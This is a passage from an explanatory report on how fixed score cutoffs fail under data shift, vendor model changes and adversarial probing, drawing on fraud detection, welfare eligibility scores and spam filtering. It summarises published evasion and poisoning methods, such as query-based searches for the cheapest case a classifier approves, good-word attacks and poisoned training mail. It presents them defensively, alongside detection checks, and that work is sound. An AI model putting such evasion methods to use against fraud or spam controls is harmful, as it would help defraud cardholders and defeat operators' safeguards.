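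Even with monthly updates, every method's F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, declined over the period. For most of the classifiers, withholding uncertain apps lowered F1 on the rest, because the rule removed correct malware detections faster than it removed errors. Five of the 16 confidence scores did improve F1, including all four versions of a method called Transcendent. When the researchers ran some of the methods on three other collections of apps, the monthly decline was mild in one and absent in two, so its severity depends on the data even within malware detection.

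Tests of language models have found both kinds of failure. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested two small models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on tasks that involve picking an answer from a list. The smaller model was right 73.3% of the time on familiar tasks but only 18.4% of the time when sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, where its calibration error was 0.47. Fine-tuning it on the familiar tasks and applying temperature scaling reduced that error to 0.11, but accuracy rose only to 19.2%.

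The confidence values had become much more realistic, but automatic decisions were still unsafe. On the bank questions and a set of financial tweets, even the 5% of decisions with the highest confidence were wrong 30–60% of the time. Ranking decisions by confidence was still somewhat useful, since these were right more often than the average decision. But an operator who wanted an error rate near 10% would have had to defer almost every decision.

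Saeed and colleagues also set cutoffs with a statistical guarantee that, on cases like the calibration data, the error rate would probably stay below 10%. They tested the cutoffs in nine settings where the cases differed from that data, with three training runs each, for a total of 27 tests per model. When the cutoffs used confidence alone, the error rate exceeded the limit in 15 tests for the smaller model and 5 for the larger one. A learned score that also used the number of options and the margin between the top two reduced these failures to 5 and 3. The method for setting the cutoff was the same, so the improvement came from a better measure of risk.

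How far the cases have shifted also matters. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026), small language models picked out names in financial text. On text fairly close to the training data, 58.8% of sentences contained an error, and keeping only the highest-confidence sentences reduced this to about 15–25%. On more distant text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence measure separated out a usefully large group of correct ones.

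A calibration method that works best on familiar data may also lose that advantage after a shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares two versions of a method that learns confidence from how often a model's answers agree. One version did well on familiar data, but when researchers calibrated it on one kind of math problem and tested it on another, it did worse than the model's raw probabilities. The other version reduced calibration error across languages from 0.14 to 0.08. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that training on math problems led to better calibration on general-knowledge and science questions than most alternatives, but clear miscalibration remained.

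### How much of the damage is just lower accuracy

A model that makes more errors will usually make more confident errors, even if its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, argue that this explains most of the loss in performance when the data change. They studied 84 image classifiers and replaced the usual confidence score with a better one computed from the same outputs wherever this helped. A classifier's accuracy then almost entirely determined how well it performed when it could defer cases. The scores became worse at ranking errors below correct answers on new and corrupted images, but by about as much as the fall in accuracy would predict.

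One of their classifiers was right on 80.8% of clean images and 58.9% of images with the second of five levels of corruption. Deferring the least confident 41% of the corrupted images brought its accuracy on the rest back to 80.8%. With the usual confidence score, it would have had to defer 48%. The order of the scores was therefore still useful, but most operators could not review nearly that many extra cases. The payment company's reviewers, for example, handle about 3% of payments.

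Later work supports this explanation only in part. The widening gap that Rabanser and Papernot reported doesn't contradict it, because the size of that gap depends on a model's accuracy. In the satellite study, average accuracy under the heaviest cloud was 15%, so there were few correct decisions to find. The malware results are harder to explain this way, because the detector with the highest F1 was not the best at ranking its errors at any labeling budget. However, Herzog and colleagues didn't tune each detector's confidence score as Cattelan and Silva did, so tuning might have fixed some of the poor rankings.

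An operator with labels can check which explanation fits by tracking an AUC for confidence, which is the chance that a right decision has higher confidence than a wrong one. Herzog and colleagues call this measure "failure AUROC" and compute it every month. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones no better than chance. If accuracy falls while the AUC holds steady, a stricter cutoff can lower the error rate, though it sends more cases to review. If the AUC falls toward 0.5, moving the cutoff will achieve little. The operator should compute the AUC separately for blocks and approvals and check the band error rates as well, because two models with the same AUC can make different numbers of errors at the very top of the ranking.

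### When a vendor changes the scores

Scores can also change because someone has updated the model, even if the cases stay the same. An operator who buys or borrows scores, rather than building the model, may not know when this happens.

The best-documented example is the Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates how toxic a comment is from 0 to 1. Vidgen and colleagues had to recalibrate it, along with one other classifier. Websites set fixed cutoffs on its scores. In the comment software Coral, for example, a commenter whose text scores above the cutoff gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above the cutoff, it goes to a moderator instead of being posted.

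For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored about 100,000 texts with Perspective in February 2023. Other researchers had scored the same texts by September 2020 and had chosen them so that about 25,000 fell in each quarter of the scale.

| Perspective score | Texts by September 2020 | Same texts in February 2023 |
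|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

A website with a cutoff of 0.75 would have flagged about 79% fewer of the same texts. The researchers also scored the opening of each text separately. The number of openings scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and only 232 crossed 0.5 in the other direction. A moderation team would have seen a shorter queue and might have concluded that its users were behaving more politely.

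Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the changes. Jigsaw posted some updates to a mailing list but warned that scores could change without notice. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They criticize it for offering neither a change log nor a way to stay on an older version, but accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model as slurs and coded language changed. The new scores may well have been more accurate, but a cutoff chosen for the old scores could still be wrong for the new ones.

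Perspective's scores were also hard to read as probabilities from the start. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized them on a dataset that was half toxic. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated for that mix, correcting for the base rate would turn a score of 0.80 into only an 11% chance of toxicity on a site where 3% of comments are toxic.

The simplest protection against changes in a vendor's model is a control set, which Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for public rankings of language models. A website can store a few thousand comments, many of them near its cutoff, and score them again every day. Because the comments stay the same, the vendor has changed the model if more than a handful cross the cutoff. The site then needs labels to find out whether the new scores are better and where the cutoff should go. It should also save the date with every score, because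 scores stored in different years may come from different models. For example, the forum software Discourse has a Perspective plugin that can score old posts and store the results.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Websites can't reuse their old cutoffs with a new model. Until the shutdown, they can run Perspective and its replacement on the same recent comments, have people label those that score near either cutoff, and compare the errors. After that, they can compare the new tool only with saved Perspective scores, including those that Hartmann and colleagues have published for 5.9 million texts. Those texts come from 77 research datasets, so a cutoff that works on them may still be wrong for a particular site's comments.

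## Recognizing when adversaries are probing for the cutoff

A control set shows when a vendor has changed its model, but it can't show when fraudsters have changed their tactics, because the stored cases stay the same. Fraudsters learn which tactics work partly by probing, which means submitting cases to learn from the responses where a cutoff lies. An operator may notice the probes or, later, an unusual number of bad cases just on the approved side of the cutoff.

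### What each decision reveals

When a system blocks payments that score above a fixed cutoff, the sender learns from each decision whether the payment scored above or below it.

A guessing game shows how quickly such answers add up. One player picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the other asks yes-or-no questions that each split the remaining numbers in half. After ten answers, the size of the range is

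1,000 / 2¹⁰ = 1,000 / 1,024 ≈ 0.98

so about one number remains. A wider range gives little protection, since even a million numbers take only about 20 questions.

Fraudsters have a harder task because they never see the score. They can vary some features of a payment, such as its amount, but the model combines these with many others. Ten answers might therefore reveal roughly how large a purchase one card can make at one shop, which is useful to a fraudster by itself, but not that the company's cutoff is 0.80.

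Holding payments for human review can also help probers, because a sender who has to wait can guess that the score fell in the review band between the two cutoffs. The company can't avoid telling senders the outcome, since honest customers need to know whether their payments went through. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) points out that probers need only the access every ordinary user has.

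### Finding the cheapest case that gets through

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned probing into a mathematical problem. Their adversary has an ideal case in mind, such as the email that would sell the most, and every change to it has a cost because a weaker pitch sells less. The adversary starts with one case that the system blocks and one that it approves, and can submit others to see what happens. The goal is to find an approved case whose cost is as low as possible:

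lowest cost = min a(x), over all cases x that the system approves

Here a(x) is the cost to the adversary of using case x. Lowd and Meek asked how many test cases this takes as the number of features grows. They treat a system as easy to reverse-engineer if the number of test cases grows polynomially, for example with the square of the number of features, rather than exponentially.

Their main results are about linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products and compare the total with a cutoff. Many spam filters worked this way in 2005. If the features can take any numerical value, an adversary can get as close as it likes to the lowest cost with a polynomial number of tests.

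Yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a certain word, make the model much harder to learn. Lowd and Meek proved that just finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every such problem quickly. But if all changes count equally, the adversary can still efficiently find an approved case that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning most of what the model does.

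*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends this result to a broader family of models, with curved or straight boundaries. An adversary may need a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of features to map the whole boundary of such a model, but far fewer to find a nearly optimal way past it. A vendor who shows that a model is hard to copy has therefore not shown that it is hard to evade.

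Some systems resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek describe one that approves only two exact cases, so an adversary who knows one can find the other only by luck or by trying almost every possible case. But a payment system that strict would turn away nearly all honest customers.

Probing is easier in the theory than in practice. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that letting the adversary submit any case it can describe is an idealization. They also count the tests but attach no penalty to them, whereas a fraudster who fails a test may lose a stolen card.

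### Why payments are harder to probe

The first obstacle that Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* is the cost of cards. Every test payment requires a stolen or cloned card, which the bank may block afterward. If a fraudster finds one boundary in ten tests, about half of them fail, and each failure gets a card blocked, the search uses up about five cards.

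The result of testing one card may not apply to the next. Fraud models take into account a card's past payments, so the same purchase can look normal on one card and suspicious on another. The models also use information that fraudsters can't see, such as the number of recent frauds at a particular payment terminal.

Feedback is also slow and ambiguous. The system may approve a payment that an investigator later finds suspicious, so a fraudster can't be sure that an approved card will stay usable. Automatic checks limit how often anyone can use a card. The operator may also retrain the model in the meantime, which moves the boundary and makes the fraudster's earlier results outdated.

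A large supply of cards weakens most of these obstacles. Lunghi and colleagues consider a fraudster with unlimited cards, who could use each card just once, ignore any later block on it, and finish before the model changed. They don't think an unlimited supply is realistic, and leave open how many cards a serious attack would take. But Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes criminals releasing hundreds of thousands of stolen accounts at a time. At five cards per boundary, a fraudster with access to such a release would not run out.

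Researchers have studied few of these obstacles together. Lunghi and colleagues found only a handful of papers on attacks against fraud detection, and those that modeled a changing stream of cases left out delayed feedback. Operators may therefore underestimate probing and leave the system exposed, or overestimate it and choose a more robust but less accurate model that misses ordinary frauds or blocks more honest customers.

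### Card testing in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented probing in payments is card testing, which the industry also calls enumeration. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) defines it as automated testing of payment details through online purchases to guess a full card number, security code or expiration date. Card testers mainly want to know whether a card works. They are not necessarily looking for a score cutoff, but they supply the working cards that someone probing for a cutoff would need.

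Card testers do adapt to another kind of cutoff, the rate limit, which many merchants use to block a sender who makes too many attempts in a short time. According to Visa, testers now spread their attempts across merchants around the world and go slowly enough at each one to stay under its limit. No single merchant sees anything unusual, so a company that monitors only its own traffic can miss the attack.

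Card testing is increasing, but the losses Visa links to it are falling. These losses were 16% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026). In the first half of 2026, card testing volume rose 35% from a year earlier while losses fell 21.4%, Visa (2026) announced in November. Visa also blocked three times as many test transactions as in the previous six months.

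These figures suggest that blocking works, but some losses may not have happened yet. Criminals often hold cards for a long time before selling them. When Visa examined data from two criminal marketplaces, it linked 85–93% of the accounts to card testing at least 12 months earlier. Much of the damage from testing in early 2026 may therefore not show up until 2027.

Evidence on AI tools is less precise. In its 2025 report, Visa counted 477% more mentions of "AI Agent" on underground forums, but this measures what criminals discuss, not what they do. In the November 2026 announcement, Visa says that attackers use AI, including agents, to look for weaknesses and test payment controls, and that AI has mostly made existing kinds of fraud faster and larger rather than creating new ones. American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (2026) quotes a company official who says fraudsters can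 now "test, adapt and refine tactics in near real time." If so, retraining a model every month gives little protection, because a fraudster can find and use the new boundary before the next retraining.

All these figures come from Visa, a card network that sells fraud protection, and most are percentages without the underlying counts. The "payment controls" that criminals test could be rate limits, security-code checks or fraud scores, and Visa does not report how often anyone searches for a score cutoff. Banks rarely publish such evidence either, since they treat fraud data as confidential. There is little public evidence of score probing, so operators have to look for it in their own data.

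### Bunching at welfare cutoffs

An adversary who has found the cutoff wants to give up as little as possible, so its cases tend to land just on the approved side. Economists call this pile-up bunching. Some of the clearest public examples come from welfare programs, where governments use scores to decide who is poor enough for help.

Colombia gave families a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on their housing, utilities, education, and household makeup and income. In cities, people who scored 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the scores of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. In the early years, they found no clear drop in the number of people just above 47. Sometime after July 1997, the government gave local officials the scoring formula. From 1998, the number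 of people dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew over time.

Camacho and Conover then recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the original scores, so in general nobody had typed over the final score. More likely, someone had changed the answers. They looked for families whose results on all four parts of the score exactly matched those of another family in the same town and month. In the places and months with the most matches, they found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with 50% of people in a national survey from 1993.

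In one town, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31. An analyst who looked only for a cluster of scores next to the cutoff of 47 would have missed them.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores, a third of the number who should have qualified. The break in the scores at the cutoff was larger in towns with closer mayoral elections, which fits their explanation that politicians lowered scores to win votes. For its next round of interviews, starting in 2003, the government wrote a new formula and kept it secret.

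In the country of Georgia, households bunched below a welfare cutoff by asking for another interview. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2022) studied a program in which benefits drop sharply for households that score above 65,000. A household that thinks its score is wrong can request a new assessment after a year. About 10% of households just below the cutoff did so, compared with about 30% of those just above it. The rate of reassessments started by the agency did not jump at the cutoff.

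The researchers used a density test, which compares estimates of how common scores are just below and just above a cutoff. The test's p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real break at the cutoff. It was 0.125 for first interviews, which is weak evidence of a break, and 0.001 for final interviews, which is strong evidence.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano call these requests manipulation, but the rules allow them, and a household that makes one may be honest. Scores can bunch below the cutoff simply because people just above it try again more often, and some score lower the second time. Online shoppers who retry a declined payment could produce the same pattern.

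With both fraud and welfare scores, people gain by landing on one side of a cutoff. Colombian officials had the welfare formula and could enter whatever answers they liked, and Georgian households received their scores. Fraudsters, however, see only approvals and refusals from a model that changes, so they will usually know the cutoff only roughly, and the careful ones will leave a margin. An operator should therefore expect a broad bump in scores below the cutoff more often than a sharp break at it.

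### Four checks on a fraud score

The hypothetical payment company can start by counting payments on both sides of its lower cutoff, 0.02. Suppose fraudsters get 400 extra payments through in one week by keeping them just under this cutoff.

| | Ordinary week | Week with bunching |
|---|---|---|
| Payments scored 0.019 to 0.020 (approved) | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| Payments scored 0.020 to 0.021 (reviewed) | 1,300 | 1,300 |
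| Share of these on the approved side | 51.9% | 58.1% |
| Fraud among those scored 0.019 to 0.020 | 1.9% | 23.7% |
| All approved payments | 962,300 | 962,700 |
| Fraud among all approved payments | 0.21% | 0.25% |

The whole approved band grows by only 0.04%, which nobody would notice. Among cases next to the cutoff, however, the approved share rises from 51.9% to 58.1%, and chance alone would rarely take it above 54%. The company should compare this share with the share in its own ordinary weeks, not with 50%, because lower scores are usually more common than higher ones.

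A density test uses more of the data and doesn't depend on a single choice of score range. But at this volume it will also detect harmless irregularities. The company can run the same test at scores where nothing changes, such as 0.015 and 0.025, to learn how large a break to expect when no one is probing. In Georgia, the only clear break was at 65,000, even though benefits also changed at several other scores.

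Bursts of nearly identical attempts can reveal probing before it succeeds. The company can group attempts that share a device, a delivery address or an amount, much as Camacho and Conover grouped families by their answers. A long series of payments that differ in only one detail, some approved and some refused, is worth investigating. Since testers spread their attempts across merchants, a card network or payment processor is more likely to see the whole series than a single shop is.

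The most direct check is to review a random sample of payments just inside the approved band for fraud. A sample of 100 payments scored between 0.019 and 0.020 would contain about two frauds in an ordinary week and about 24 in the week with bunching. Reviewing it would add only 0.3% to the reviewers' work. Reviewers will miss some frauds, so the company should also track whether the sampled payments are later disputed.

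The company should run the same checks at its upper cutoff. Payments that score just below 0.80 go to reviewers, so fraudsters gain less by staying under that cutoff. They gain much more if nobody reviews the middle band, as on some Stripe plans.

These checks work best against fraudsters who stay close to the boundary. If fraudsters copy honest customers well enough to score 0.001, no bump will appear at 0.02, and the sample from just inside the band will look normal. Sethi and colleagues argue that very strict models can make this problem worse. Such models are harder to get past because they approve only a narrow range of cases, but anyone who does get past one looks almost exactly like an honest user.

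### Innocent causes of bunching

Round prices are a common cause of bumps in the distribution of scores. Shops sell many things for $49.99 or $100, and if the model weights the amount heavily, thousands of similar purchases can get nearly the same score. If that score is 0.0195, the company will see a bump just under its cutoff even if every customer is honest. A popular new product with a single price could create such a bump within a day.

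The model can also create bumps. Some models sort cases into a limited number of groups and give every case in a group the same score. Vendors may round their scores, as Stripe does. A new version of a model can move these bumps, so the company should check whether a bump appeared on the day of an update.

Camacho and Conover ruled out several innocent causes before concluding that someone had altered the scores. They counted how many combinations of answers the formula allowed at each score and found no jump at 47. A recession in 1999 could have made more families poor, but household surveys from 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits, showed no break when scored with the same formula. They also found no sign that officials had moved on to poorer neighborhoods over time.

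A payment company can similarly check whether the bump existed before the cutoff and whether it consists mostly of payments for one product or at one price. If the company later moves the cutoff for another reason, a bump caused by prices will stay where it was, while one caused by fraudsters will eventually move to the new cutoff. The sampled outcomes are usually the quickest guide. If only two of the 100 sampled payments turn out to be fraud, the bump is probably harmless, however clearly it shows up in a density test.

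## What spam filtering shows about a cutoff under constant attack

Payment companies rarely publish what they know about probing, but anyone with a mailbox can collect spam. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett (2003) recommended that researchers study spam partly for this reason, and knew of no public dataset of real fraudulent transactions. Spammers and filter designers have been responding to each other since the 1990s, so email shows what happens to a cutoff over many rounds of attack and repair.

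### Scoring a message by its words

Early filters used handwritten rules, such as blocking every message that contained the word "click." Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, replaced the rules with a naive Bayes model. The model estimates how often each word appears in junk and in legitimate mail, then treats the words in a new message as independent pieces of evidence. The filter flagged a message only if its estimated probability of being junk was above 99.9%, because losing a legitimate message usually harms a user more than seeing a junk one.

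Sahami and colleagues trained the filter on a year of one person's mail and tested it on the next week's 222 messages. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. If its scores had been calibrated, fewer than one in 1,000 flagged messages would have been legitimate, but 3 of the 39 were. The researchers had not expected accurate probabilities, because the model counts each word as a separate clue even though words like "free" and "money" often appear together. The three mistakes did little harm, since one was a forwarded junk message and the others were unimportant news stories.

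The programmer Paul Graham popularized the method. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, calculated a spam probability for each word from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. In one example, "promotion" had a probability of 0.99, "valuable" 0.82 and "sorry" 0.08. For three words, the formula for combining them is

score = p₁p₂p₃ / (p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃))

The product of the three probabilities is 0.06494, and the product of their complements is 0.00166. The score is therefore 0.06494 / (0.06494 + 0.00166), or about 0.975. Graham's filter combined the 15 words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5 and treated any message scoring above 0.9 as spam. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and raised no false alarms.

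When senders had not tried to beat the filter, few messages scored near the middle, because multiplying the probabilities of many strong clues pushes most scores close to 0 or 1. Graham therefore thought the exact cutoff hardly mattered. But if a spammer adds "shortest," which had a probability of 0.047, to the three words above, the score falls from 0.975 to 0.66, well under the cutoff. With 15 words in the calculation, a spammer would usually need to add more than one such word.

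SpamBayes, a free filter first released in September 2002, built on Graham's ideas and added an "unsure" class. It gives each message one score for spam and another for legitimate mail. If both are high or both are low, it marks the message unsure and leaves the decision to the user. A sales pitch padded with innocent words can score high on both, so the filter may mark it unsure instead of legitimate. The user then has to review it, and has more messages to review as padding becomes common.

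### Mail that changes from week to week

Graham's formula has no term for the base rate, which amounts to assuming that half of all mail is spam. Fawcett showed that no fixed assumption would hold, because the share of spam in one person's mailbox ranged from 32% to 90% on different days of a single month. Even if the word evidence were perfectly accurate, correcting for the base rate would turn a score of 0.9 into a probability of 81% on the day with the lowest share of spam and 99% on the day with the highest.

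The vocabulary of spam changes too. Fawcett searched a 2002 spam archive for sudden increases in word use. Words from a bank-transfer scam, such as "nigeria" and "beneficiary," surged in week 18. In April 2003, spammers advertised playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, and within months the words specific to that campaign had lost most of their value for identifying spam. Other words, such as "free," came back throughout the year. A filter that quickly discards old mail will adapt to new campaigns, but it may have to relearn the seasonal ones.

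Spammers also disguised words, for example by writing "v.ia.g.ra" or by inserting invisible HTML comments inside them. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Microsoft's Hotmail service used numeric codes that mail programs display as ordinary letters. Honest senders rarely use such codes, so the trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 spammers had dropped it. Over the same period, the share of Hotmail's spam that broke up words with comments or other tags rose from 7% to 15%. Those tricks came in many versions, some of them hard to detect.

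### Adding innocent words

A spammer can also leave the sales pitch alone and add words typical of legitimate mail. John Graham-Cumming, who worked on a Bayesian filter called POPFile, tried this in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that adding random words got only 0.04% of the messages delivered. A second attack put a remote image in each message so that the sender could tell when one had got through. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that could get a spam past that user's filter. A mail program can stop this attack by not loading remote images.

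Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer would need to add to get blocked spam past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which sets the weights of all the words together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through and, in brackets, the number of test messages the spammer must first send.

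| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing until enough good words turn up | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing to find the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

A spammer can guess which words to add, without testing them, by picking ones that are common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. Random dictionary words backfired because so many spammers had already padded their messages with them that the average one made a message look more like spam.

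To test words, the spammer starts with one message that the filter delivers and one that it blocks. The spammer changes the delivered message one word at a time to be more like the blocked one, until the filter blocks it too. This version is only just over the cutoff, so the spammer can add dictionary words to it one by one and keep those that get it delivered. Lowd and Meek thought a spammer who wants to reach 10 million mailboxes could reasonably send 100,000 test messages, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 mailboxes.

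The more accurate filter was easier to beat by testing. Before any attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it gave some innocent words such large weights that a few well-chosen ones could outweigh the words in a sales pitch. Training it to use smaller weights forced spammers to add 60–100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. An operator who compares models only on past mail could therefore choose the one that spammers will defeat first.

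The position of the cutoff also matters. Lowd and Meek set it so that each filter blocked 10% of the mail that users had labeled legitimate, though some of those labels were wrong. When they briefly tried 5%, both filters became more vulnerable, probably because this required a higher cutoff, so the score of a blocked spam message had to fall less to get through.

Graham had argued that spammers could not guess which words would get a message past a filter, because those words differ for each person. Much of Graham's legitimate mail mentioned the programming language Lisp, and none of the spam did. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported a filtering rate still above 99.7% a year later, even though spammers had begun writing messages to beat Bayesian filters. That is one person's result with a personal filter. A large provider usually has too few labels from each user to rely on personal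 filters alone. If it uses one filter for everybody, a spammer can open an account, test messages on it and send the ones that get through to millions of other people.

### Retraining and poisoned training mail

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defense, frequent retraining. They added innocent words to the spam in a set of 5,000 recent messages and retrained both filters on the set, giving these messages extra weight. Before retraining, the attacks had reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and 99.9%. Afterward, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attacks. The added words now appeared so often in spam that they no longer suggested a legitimate message.

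But the spammer in this experiment kept using the old list of words, and Lowd and Meek did not test a second round. They assumed that an operator can retrain faster than spammers can find a new list, but in practice the outcome depends on which side is faster.

Retraining also lets spammers influence the filter through the mail it learns from. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment in which researchers added common English words to the spam used for training. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam, which raised the scores of ordinary mail. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Legitimate messages had crossed the cutoff even though neither the messages nor the cutoff had changed.

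Graham-Cumming then tried to poison a filter in the opposite direction by sending it spam messages that each contained one made-up word. The made-up words filled the filter's records and diluted the evidence against the old words. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered. The attack also required the filter to retrain itself on its own decisions, which an operator can avoid.

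Later researchers found a stronger attack, in which someone who controlled 1% of SpamBayes's training messages could make the filter useless. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, compared it to the 2004 experiment and said that spammers did not seem to be using such attacks. Mason helped develop SpamAssassin, another widely used filter, and had worked on the 2004 experiment, but this is one developer's impression. Spammers also had little reason to cause false alarms, since blocking other people's mail does not get their own delivered.

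### From words to senders

A large provider can see the same campaign arrive in thousands of mailboxes, so it can judge the sender as well as the words. According to *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a summary of a 2006 paper by Google engineer Bradley Taylor, Gmail gave each sender a reputation from 0% (all spam) to 100% (no spam), based on users' reports and the filter's own past decisions about that sender's mail. Gmail blocked mail from senders below one cutoff, delivered mail from senders above another, and passed the rest to a filter that examined the message. Metro suggests 5% and 80% as example cutoffs. Payments use the same three bands, but there the middle band goes to human reviewers instead of a second model.

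Few senders were close to a cutoff. Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, quotes Taylor as saying that the reputation scores of spammers' domains clustered around zero and those of most other domains between 90 and 100. eBay had a score of 98.2, high enough that Gmail exempted its mail from filtering. Many of the messages between these two groups came from legitimate bulk senders with careless mailing practices.

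Filtering by reputation only works if spammers can't forge the sender's name. Providers therefore use SPF, which lists the computers allowed to send mail for a domain, and DKIM, which adds a cryptographic signature. Spammers can pass these checks too, because anyone can register a domain and sign messages with it. According to Metro's summary, Gmail could authenticate about 40% of spam in 2006 but could not authenticate 26% of legitimate mail. Authentication is still useful because it connects each message to the sender's reputation.

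Some signals are much harder for spammers to fake than others. Spammers can easily add innocent words to a message, and new domains and network addresses are cheap. In the 2000s, at least one criminal group rented out hijacked computers, each with its own address, for $3 a month each. A good reputation is harder to fake because the sender has to send mail that thousands of people don't report, and a single spam campaign can ruin it.

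Spammers can still use someone else's reputation. *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Gmail's defenses by Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes spammers who opened thousands of accounts at respected free email services. They paid people to solve the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups, or tricked people into solving them.

User reports arrive quickly but are incomplete. Taylor and colleagues write that many people rarely or never report spam. If fewer than half the recipients report a new campaign, most copies could enter the training data as legitimate mail. Users also seldom look in their spam folders, so they report too few false alarms. An operator who assumes that every unreported decision was correct will underestimate errors in both automatic bands.

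Google also gave up a way to get better user reports in order to hide its scores. Sorting each Gmail spam folder by score would help users find borderline messages and correct the mistakes. But Taylor and colleagues point out that spammers, who regularly test whether their messages arrive, would learn from the order how close they came to getting through.

Sender reputation still matters. Google lists network addresses, domains, authentication and user feedback among the signals its filters use. Spamhaus, which compiles lists of spam sources, says filtering now depends on a sender's reputation and on how recipients engage with its mail. Spamhaus knows of no provider that still exempts trusted senders, as Gmail once exempted eBay.

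### Better text models and published limits

Providers have kept improving their analysis of text. Google (2023) replaced the part of Gmail's spam classifier that converts text into numbers with RETVec, a system designed to handle misspellings and look-alike characters. Google says the change raised the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the model's use of specialized chips by 83%.

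These figures are Google's claims about its own system, and its announcement gives them as relative changes. If the detection rate rose by 38% of its old value, the old classifier caught at most about 72% of the spam in the test, because the new rate can't exceed 100%. Gmail has several layers of filtering, so neither figure measures how much spam reached inboxes.

Language models have made an old attack easier. Lowd and Meek noted in 2005 that a spammer could hide a list of innocent words in plausible text, either by copying paragraphs from the web or by generating sentences with a language model. Current models can write such text well and word every copy differently, which also makes copies of the same campaign harder to match. Fluent, ordinary writing is therefore weaker evidence of an honest sender than it used to be. However, a language model does not give a spammer an established domain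 or recipients who want the mail.

A capable model can also write a persuasive message without the usual vocabulary of a sales pitch. This weakens one of Graham's reasons for optimism. He expected filters to force spammers to write bland messages, little more than a greeting and a link, which would attract fewer customers. Even a persuasive message still has to contain the link or the request for money, so the filter has something to examine.

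Providers have also published a cutoff for senders, whose complaint rates must stay below 0.3%, according to Word to the Wise's *Gmail says your unsubscribe "Needs work"*. Providers planned to enforce the limit from February 2024, but delayed because email companies said the deadlines were hard to meet. Gmail measures the rate as the percentage of a sender's messages that recipients manually mark as spam, according to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*. A company that sends 100,000 messages must therefore receive fewer than 300 complaints.

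Publishing this limit is safer than publishing a score cutoff, because the simplest way to stay under it is to send mail only to people who want it. A sender can still cheat. One with 400 complaints on 100,000 messages, a rate of 0.4%, could lower its rate to 0.27% by sending 50,000 more messages to accounts it controls, unless the provider noticed and excluded those accounts. A rate can also be low because most of the sender's mail already goes to spam folders, where few people see it.

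### What carries over to fraud and moderation

The distinction between signals that are easy to fake and those that are hard to fake also applies to payments. A fraudster can easily change the amount of a purchase or the name on an order, but can't quickly create an account with three years of ordinary purchases. As with email, criminals can still take over accounts with good histories.

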